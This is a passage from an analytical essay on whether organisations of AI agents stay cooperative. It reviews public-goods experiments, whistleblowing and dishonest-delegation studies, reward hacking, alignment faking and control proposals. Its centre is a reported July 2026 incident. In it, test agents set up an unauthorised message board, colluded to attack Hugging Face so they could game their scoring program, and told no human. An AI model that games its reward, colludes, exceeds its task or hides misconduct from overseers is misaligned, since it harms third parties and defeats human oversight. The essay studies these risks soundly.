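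Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested how much agents contributed to a common fund, and added the possibility of punishment. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the group. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to the agent that gave it. Members of the group that allowed rewards and punishments got 20 more tokens to spend on them. Each token spent could raise another member's earnings by one token or lower them by three.

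The researchers compared older models that answer directly with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
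| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation, and may undermine it. That fits the idea that an agent without social motives will follow the incentives once it works them out. However, another of their reasoning models, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned longer. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting, about 30 percent of its choices were still free-riding. Agents at that setting earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if everyone had kept everything, probably because punishments destroyed so many tokens.

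The cooperative models also sustained cooperation differently from people, who punished more often than they rewarded in the original experiment. GPT-4o never punished, and Llama hardly ever did. Groups of seven copies of the same model did well with little or no punishment, but every copy always contributed something, so the results don't show whether such agents would restrain a determined free-rider, as human punishers do in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

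The rewards in these games are payments, so the games don't show whether agents respond to approval itself. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers some informal evidence. Ming Li, a computer scientist who studied it, told Science News that the agents did not change in response to votes and comments. A person with Byrnes's Approval Reward would start posting more of what others liked. But people were directing many of the agents behind the scenes, and most agents can't retain what they learn from experience anyway. In conversation, agents can agree too readily. James Zou, who has run several teams of agents, found that they tended to compromise even when they knew that one of them was the expert.

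### Reporting wrongdoing and carrying it out for others

A single agent sometimes reports wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model had evidence of serious misconduct, the means to act on it and an instruction to show initiative. The model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police.

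Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged a wider range of misconduct and found that the rate of reporting varied greatly between families of models. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when their task was complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Agents in a working organisation are likely to have complex tasks and detailed procedures, so they may be the least likely to report misconduct. But a higher reporting rate is not always better, because an agent that misreads the evidence could accuse innocent people.

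AI agents can also make it easier for people to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. They could get the machine to lie without telling it to, which presumably felt less like lying.

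Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human helpers and to language models. People did not always request more cheating from the models than from the human helpers, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out a fully dishonest request. Instructions that specifically forbade the cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

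This matters for the guardian problem because a corrupt manager who wants false invoices needs a clerk to write them, and the clerk may refuse or tell somebody. If an AI agent does the clerk's job and obeys, the company loses that check even though its rules haven't changed. The experiment used small sums and models that are now old, and later models may refuse more often. But the people who delegated never had to ask explicitly for a lie, so the effect on them didn't depend on whether a model would obey such a request.

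### Why simulated work is a weak guide

Researchers usually build a conflict between profit and ethics into these tasks, so the results can't show how often AI organisations misbehave in ordinary work. An agent may also treat an invented bank or lake as a story. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the single agent play the same roles. That makes the comparison fairer, but the single agent and the organisation may both have been acting.

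The simulations also leave out most of what makes human institutions last. A GovSim game ends after 12 simulated months, and a consultancy writes only one proposal. No agent is dismissed, builds a reputation or trains a successor. An organisation that behaves well in one task might slowly get worse over a year, and one that behaves badly might improve if its owners could learn from its mistakes.

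Many of the teams consist of copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a recent study using GovSim, chose this design because differences in ability could otherwise create leaders or exploiters. This makes the experiment cleaner but less like a real market or supply chain, where agents from different companies would meet. The study ran each arrangement five times, with models such as GPT-4.1 that stronger ones have since overtaken. With so few runs, a rare disaster could easily go unseen. If one run in 20 ended in collapse, five runs would include no collapse 77 percent of the time.

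### The message board of July 2026

Agents did real harm in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could find ways into software, and each was meant to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 came to share a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

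METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents acted as a group. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

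Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They began looking for a way to fool the program they thought would score their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

Within a few days, the agents developed some features of an institution. They assigned owners to shared files, let each other pause or veto work, and began signing important messages so that no other agent could impersonate them. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and those who accepted often passed parts of the work to others. The rules didn't always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

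METR did not notice agents free-riding on each other's work. Agents shared discoveries that were no use to them, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. When one agent hesitated to keep such a promise, another pressed it to go ahead because the result could save hundreds of others. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so they had little left to lose. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scoring program as a reason and only 21 mentioned helping the others. An AI system sorted these reasons, and METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

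Very few agents objected. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR describes one that decided to stay out because the activity was malicious. Another carried on but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and complied when another agent vetoed this as manipulation. A more typical agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

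None of the agents in METR's records told a human about the attack. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone outside. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, even though its members were carrying out the attack.

Human employees rarely report fraud either. The rough estimate from Dyck and colleagues' figures was that each employee who knows of a fraud has a 0.3 percent chance of exposing it. But if 1,200 people had known of this attack and each had independently had that chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report would have been 97 percent. The comparison is loose, because employees have months to decide and know where to find a journalist or regulator. Copies of one model are also far from independent. If one copy does not report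 the attack, the others probably won't either, so adding more copies does little to make exposure more likely.

Skade cited this incident as a contrast with human social instincts, and the agents' silence towards humans supports him. But the agents kept their promises to each other, shared their work and mostly respected vetoes, as members of a loyal kickback ring would. Their cooperation made the attack possible. The greater danger in an organisation of such agents could be that they unite behind a goal its owners never approved, rather than that infighting breaks it apart.

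One incident can't show how common such conduct is. OpenAI supplied the records and had picked most of them by searching for agents that used the board, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have behaved on it. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain some of the teamwork. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody knows whether more of them would have reconsidered.

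METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, because no human team could have done so in six days. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the records. It may have missed objections or made the group look better organised than it was. There was also no comparison group. If OpenAI had given half of the agents a clear way to contact a person, comparing the two halves would have shown how much of the agents' silence came from having nobody to tell.

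## What could keep an organisation of AIs stable

In July, a way to contact a person would have made a difference only if some of the agents had wanted to use it. What an AI agent wants, or acts as if it wants, depends largely on its training. Some writers expect training to remove whatever acts as an AI's conscience, while others think that laws, shared judgments or well-placed checks could serve the same purpose as a conscience.

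### Why training might remove good intentions

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Skade considers this reward by far the most important incentive in an AI macroagent. In his view, the AI's goals may be quite different, but it will usually act as if it were pursuing reward, because training kept the ways of thinking that scored well.

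A well-meaning AI therefore has to score about as well as a ruthless one. If it scores lower, Skade argues, training will replace its good intentions with something that scores higher. Human institutions also reward ruthless people at times, as Wells Fargo did. But a sales target can only tempt an honest employee or push her out of her job, while training changes the agent itself.

The argument depends on a gap between the reward and what the developer wants. If the reward were perfect, an honest agent would get the top score and training would not change its honesty. Imagine an AI purchasing agent that handles 100 orders and earns a point for each good purchase. On ten of them it could claim a saving it never made, which would add half a point if the auditors missed the claim and lose two points if they caught it. If the auditors catch half of all false claims, each one loses 0.75 points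 on average, and training favors honesty. But if they catch half on eight of those orders and only 5 percent on the other two, an agent that cheats on just those two scores 100.75 on average, compared with 100 for an honest agent.

That small advantage can make cheating common if training goes on for long. If each round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring behavior by the ratio of the two scores, 1.0075, a model that begins by cheating on the two orders one time in 1,000 would cheat on them half the time after about 925 rounds. The advantage would disappear if the auditors caught 20 percent of false claims on those orders. Preventing cheating therefore depends on how well they check the orders where it is hardest to detect, and a good average detection rate doesn't help much.

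Unlike the training in this example, real training can strengthen only behavior the model tries. An agent that never considers making a false claim is never rewarded for one, much as most clerks never look for a bribe. This gives honesty only limited protection, because training involves so many attempts. An agent that cheats once in a million orders would cheat about ten times in ten million, and each success would make further cheating more likely.

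Skade mentions two ways around the problem but calls them long shots. An AI with good values might realise that training could change those values, and deliberately score as well as a ruthless AI to protect them. During training it would look exactly like the ruthless AI, and would even make the same two false claims. Alternatively, researchers might learn to detect when a decision did not come from the model's usual, well-meaning way of thinking, and train against such decisions. This second approach requires a model that already has reliably good values, and a dependable detector, which nobody has yet made.

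Even a flawed reward does not have to turn the agents against each other. The clerk's colleague would have gained only 250 dollars by saving the company 50,000, because 200 people shared the profit. A developer can give each of 200 agents full credit for the same saving, because a training score, unlike money, does not have to be divided. This removes the reason to free-ride, but it makes learning harder, because each agent's score then depends mostly on what the other 199 did. If the shared score is flawed, the agents will learn to cheat together. Skade's argument is therefore a better reason to expect an organisation that works smoothly towards the wrong target than one that collapses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out about their scoring program fit the first description.

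### Whether AIs will have anything like Approval Reward

Training can remove an AI's good motives only if it had them in the first place. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives different answers about Approval Reward for three kinds of AI.

The first is the language model, which learns by imitating people. Optimists think that imitation has already given the models the motive, and point to how decently they usually behave. Pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes stays neutral because he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. When a reader objected that engineers were already building sophisticated systems that don't act like ruthless maximisers, he cited AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go by playing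 against itself. AlphaZero pursues only victory, and he says nobody knows how to build a superhuman Go player that doesn't.

Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to be reinforcement-learning agents, which get their abilities mainly from reward. These would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function. Almost all existing reward functions depend on what a system does, not on what it thinks. Scientists don't understand the human version well enough to copy it, and an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. A company that managed to add it might also fall behind competitors that left it out.

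The third kind is the utility maximiser, an idealised agent that ranks possible outcomes and always takes the action with the best expected result. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward cannot fit this framework under the usual assumptions. A clerk can want a bribe and be ashamed of wanting it, but a utility maximiser judges its desires by the outcomes they lead to, so if it would gain from the bribe, it has no reason to wish it wanted something else.

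The strongest current systems combine the first two kinds, because developers train them on human text and then by reinforcement learning. The practical question is whether reinforcement learning erodes what the model learned from human text. In the common-fund game, OpenAI's o1 models, which had extra reinforcement learning to make them reason, contributed less than GPT-4o. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better in an organisation than the older Opus 4.1. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward honesty, so more of it doesn't have to mean less conscience. The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, so a cleaner test would train a copy of one model further on a reward with a known flaw, then compare it with the original on tasks where nobody seems to be watching.

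Deliberately giving an AI a drive for approval might not make it safe. Another of Byrnes's readers worried that such an AI would alter itself to feel approved of, or find clever ways to trick people into approving. People can't easily do either, because they can't edit their own brains and others usually catch frauds in the end. Byrnes also has strong concerns about whether the drive would work in a powerful AI. It would also matter whose approval the AI wanted. An agent that cared most about other agents' opinions could have been an even more loyal member of the message board in July.

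If Byrnes is right that none of these AIs will be norm-followers, their organisations will need cheat-proof rules, which he thinks people can't invent. He allows that superintelligent AIs might devise such rules among themselves, perhaps by jointly designing a successor and then shutting down. He also mentions that many copies of one AI might share a single goal. They would then have no reason to cheat each other and could cooperate without social instincts. Their organisation could be extremely stable, but whether it benefited anyone else would depend entirely on the goal.

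### Giving AIs something to lose

Barnett's 2024 debate with Byrnes began with a proposal to give AI agents legal rights. He expects agents whose goals differ from people's to appear well before AI is strong enough to take over by force. People could alter or shut down such an agent at any time, so it would have a strong reason to hide its goals. If it could own property, sign contracts and sue, it could pursue those goals openly. His example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a human, it would risk being shut down if it stole, but it could safely earn money and buy the paperclips.

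In the clerk's calculation, this proposal works by raising *L*, the loss from a conviction. Suppose an agent can gain 50,000 dollars from a fraud with a 5 percent chance of exposure. If it owns nothing and its owner plans to replace it next month, it might lose the equivalent of 10,000 dollars if exposed, an expected loss of only 500. If it owns a business worth 2 million that a court would confiscate, the expected loss is 100,000, which is more than it would gain from the fraud. But the penalty has to take away the property. Deactivating one of a thousand copies would hardly deter an agent that cares only about paperclips, because the others would go on making them.

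Byrnes replied that an agent with property could still gain by breaking other rules. He imagined an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it worked with. The AI couldn't get sick itself, and it had a 40 percent chance of being caught if it started the pandemic. If being caught means losing everything, the AI ends up on average with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its original wealth, so it goes ahead unless it dislikes risk. Making it richer doesn't help, because the possible gain grows along with the possible loss. A risk-neutral agent would be deterred only if the chance of being caught were above 50 percent.

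Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents fight only when bargaining fails, since both would be better off agreeing on the outcome without a war. Byrnes answered that a bargain with an agent that can start a pandemic is extortion, and that another agent could make the same demand five minutes later. An agent might also profit from a secret attack that it could never openly threaten. Barnett thought that in the near future people would be able to retaliate. Later, he thought, they would matter too little to be worth attacking, much as hunter-gatherers seldom stand in the way of anyone's goals today, and they could still expect something like a comfortable retirement. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because hunter-gatherers have often lost their land when others wanted it.

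Barnett's plan doesn't require AIs to have a conscience, but it assumes they are patient, have goals that trade can serve and are not yet much more capable than people. It relies on courts and police to enforce the rules, and works best while people staff them. If equally selfish AIs later became judges, they could sell verdicts, and the paperclip maker would have the money to buy them. Barnett himself recommends combining rights for AIs with technical controls on them.

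### Teaching AIs to read a community's rules

A legal system can only guide agents that understand what it requires. In *Alignment is social*, a talk based on her work in law and economics, Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that a shared way of sorting conduct into acceptable and unacceptable holds human groups together. Courts sort conduct this way, and so do colleagues discussing who left the milk out. These judgements keep changing, as they did with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, so she thinks developers should not try to give an AI a fixed list of values. It instead needs what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter any community and work out its current rules.

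Hadfield thinks agents should learn this mainly by watching what others punish. They should also notice which authority the others consult before punishing, such as a court or a council of elders. That authority has power only because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Her laboratory has been testing whether an AI newcomer does better when its instructions draw attention to punishment. The tests include "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so the newcomer cannot guess them from what would be useful.

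Her answer to the guardian problem is that everyone guards everyone else, because members expect to be punished if they fail to punish rule-breakers. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by punishing a rule-breaker and 3 points if others punish it for staying out. A selfish agent will then punish if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that others will penalise it for not doing so. Enforcement sustains itself when most agents expect this, but if few do, nobody enforces anything. A respected court can raise expectations above the threshold, but it can't give the agents any other reason to obey. Boyd and Richerson showed that the same mechanism can keep a harmful rule in place.

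Without some attachment to rules, normative competence could even make an organisation more fragile. Diplomats from countries with little corruption kept parking legally in New York for years, although nobody could make them pay fines. An agent that was good at detecting punishment and cared only about avoiding it would have noticed within days that the fines were not enforced. If many such agents worked in one institution, they would also be the first to notice its authority weakening, and a run like the one in the Soviet ministries could happen faster.

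Hadfield leaves the motive open, as one of her examples shows. A robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A worker paid the same way walks around the vase because he imagines his employer charging him for the damage, or people thinking he is an idiot and no longer inviting him to parties. An AI could learn to avoid the financial loss, but the prospect of missing parties would restrain it only if it minded missing them.

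She would keep people as judges, at least at first, and suggests that juries of ordinary citizens assess what AIs do. She stresses that an AI can follow an institution's judgments without having a vote in it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes a related approach, drawing on law for rules, methods of reasoning and ways to structure oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more cautious about how far law can go. It cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that good laws and good character have usually supported each other, and that each is vulnerable without the other.

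### Checks built into the structure

A more direct approach is to assume that the members are unreliable and limit what each of them can see and do. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system of seven AI agents for writing documents, built at the University of Southampton. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from a set of sources. A second, the Corroborator, checks every claim against the sources and rejects the draft if any claim lacks support. A third, the Critic, scores the surviving drafts out of 100 for clarity and completeness, and sends back anything below 85. The Critic can't see the sources, so it can't excuse a badly argued passage on the grounds that the evidence exists.

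Human organisations also separate roles, but they have to trust people to respect the separation. A bank can forbid its traders to talk to its advisers, but they can still talk outside work. The Critic lacks the software function that retrieves sources, and nobody can bribe that barrier, just as nobody can bribe the spikes in Hurwicz's parking lot.

Waites reports on 474 tasks, of which the system completed 69 percent. The Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 52 percent of the 733 documents it judged. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, drafts improved by about 25 points on average between the first and last version. In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. The Composer later submitted a plain list of the papers, which the Critic scored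 at 28. Its final response, which scored 85, refused to invent anything and proposed four alternatives.

Waites writes that nobody had instructed or individually rewarded this refusal, but the Composer's standing instructions forbade fabrication, and the Critic's scores went up when it refused. The near-even split of verdicts is also weak evidence that the Corroborator was accurate, since tossing a coin would produce a similar split. No outside experts checked the verdicts, and Waites did not compare the system with a single agent doing all the jobs. All the agents ran on one family of models, a person supervised them throughout, and the system drafted the paper. Waites acknowledges these limits and presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

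Using one family of models is a problem because checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of false claims independently, only 4 percent get past both. If the reviewers are copies that miss exactly the same claims, the second catches nothing the first missed. The same problem arises with honesty. Suppose an auditor, a prosecutor and a judge are all copies of one model, which has a 99 percent chance of being honest. The chance that all three are honest is also 99 percent, slightly better than the 97 percent for three independent people who are each 99 percent likely to be honest. But there is a 1 percent chance that all three copies are dishonest, in which case every check fails in every case and no honest official is left to discover it.

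Waites's agents also had no reason to defeat the checks, although they made things up. A disloyal agent would look for a way around them, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Software barriers therefore move the guardian problem to whoever writes the code and grants access. Dividing up information is also risky. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies, harmful plans got through partly because each agent saw only its own piece of the work.

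*Institutional AI* (2026) relies least on the AIs' character. It describes a "governance graph", a set of explicit rules, stored as data, that constrains agents while they work and is meant to operate the same way for any kind of AI. It accepts that human institutions also rely on moral commitment, emotion and reputation, but proposes to govern AIs through explicit, verifiable mechanisms alone. The paper thus accepts much of what Byrnes says about people, but its proposal depends on the kind of rules he thinks nobody can invent. Such rules seem more likely to work for narrow jobs such as checking citations, where a program can compare a claim with its source, than for judging whether a loan scheme is fair.

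### When institutions no longer need people

All these proposals aim to make AIs do what an institution asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this would not be enough, because institutions themselves could stop serving people. In their view, economies and states have treated people fairly well mainly because they needed people to take part.

People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States had a reason to build schools and extend the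 vote because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order.

A government could have less reason to avoid a harsh crackdown if it depended less on taxing people's work. Suppose those taxes supply 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue, and a crackdown would reduce people's work by a quarter, costing the government 20 dollars. If its leaders value the crackdown at 10 dollars, they won't order it. Once AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on people's work bring in only 8 dollars, the same crackdown costs the government 2 dollars, so the leaders order it even though they are no more callous than before.

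The main historical evidence comes from states funded by oil or similar income, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This evidence is only suggestive, because such states differ from others in many ways. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Being needed also does not guarantee good treatment, because participation gives people power only if they can refuse to take part. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on the people they enslaved.

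Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because retired people vote. That suggests people could keep some influence after they stop being economically useful. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials pay out the money. Their position might be less secure in a country where hardly anyone worked.

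Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one system could restrain the others. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies and states that insist on keeping people in charge may also lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

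If they are right, reliable AI staff could remove one of the few protections people have against a bad government. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on protesters, out of sympathy or because their own families are in the crowd, and a regime can fall when they do. AI soldiers that always followed lawful commands would make the state more stable, and whoever makes the laws would decide how it used its power. Designers who want AIs to keep institutions useful as well as stable would have to give them some way to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with strict obedience.

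### The comparison with corporations

Large corporations are already powerful, and many pursue profit in ways that conflict with what most people want. In 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that they have not destroyed the world. This seems to count against the argument that any powerful agent with the wrong goals will cause a catastrophe. During Byrnes's debate with Barnett, a reader similarly suggested to Byrnes that if institutions can restrain ruthless companies and states, they might restrain ruthless AIs. Byrnes did not find the analogy very reassuring.

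A common reply to Grace is that corporations are made up of people. This is true, but it could explain corporate restraint in several ways. Employees may refuse to do terrible things or tell a journalist about them, as the theory of social instincts predicts. The evidence for this is modest, since most employees who know of a fraud seem to keep quiet, and tobacco companies found enough staff for decades of deception. Employees also need clean air and have children, so even a callous executive has a selfish reason not to ruin the planet. Finally, people are slow and expensive to train and can't be copied, which limits how quickly any company can grow or act.

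Most of what restrains a corporation also lies outside it. Regulators can fine it, customers can leave, and rivals can hire away its best staff. These are also people or organisations of people, and none of them stays much weaker than the company for long. Grace's comparison is therefore most convincing for a single AI-run company in a world that people otherwise still run. Replacing the 200 purchasing clerks with AIs would remove some potential whistleblowers, and replacing the executives as well would remove the people with a personal stake in a livable planet, but the company would still face human inspectors, judges and customers. If they also used AIs for most of their work, we could infer little from the record of human corporations about what the company might do.
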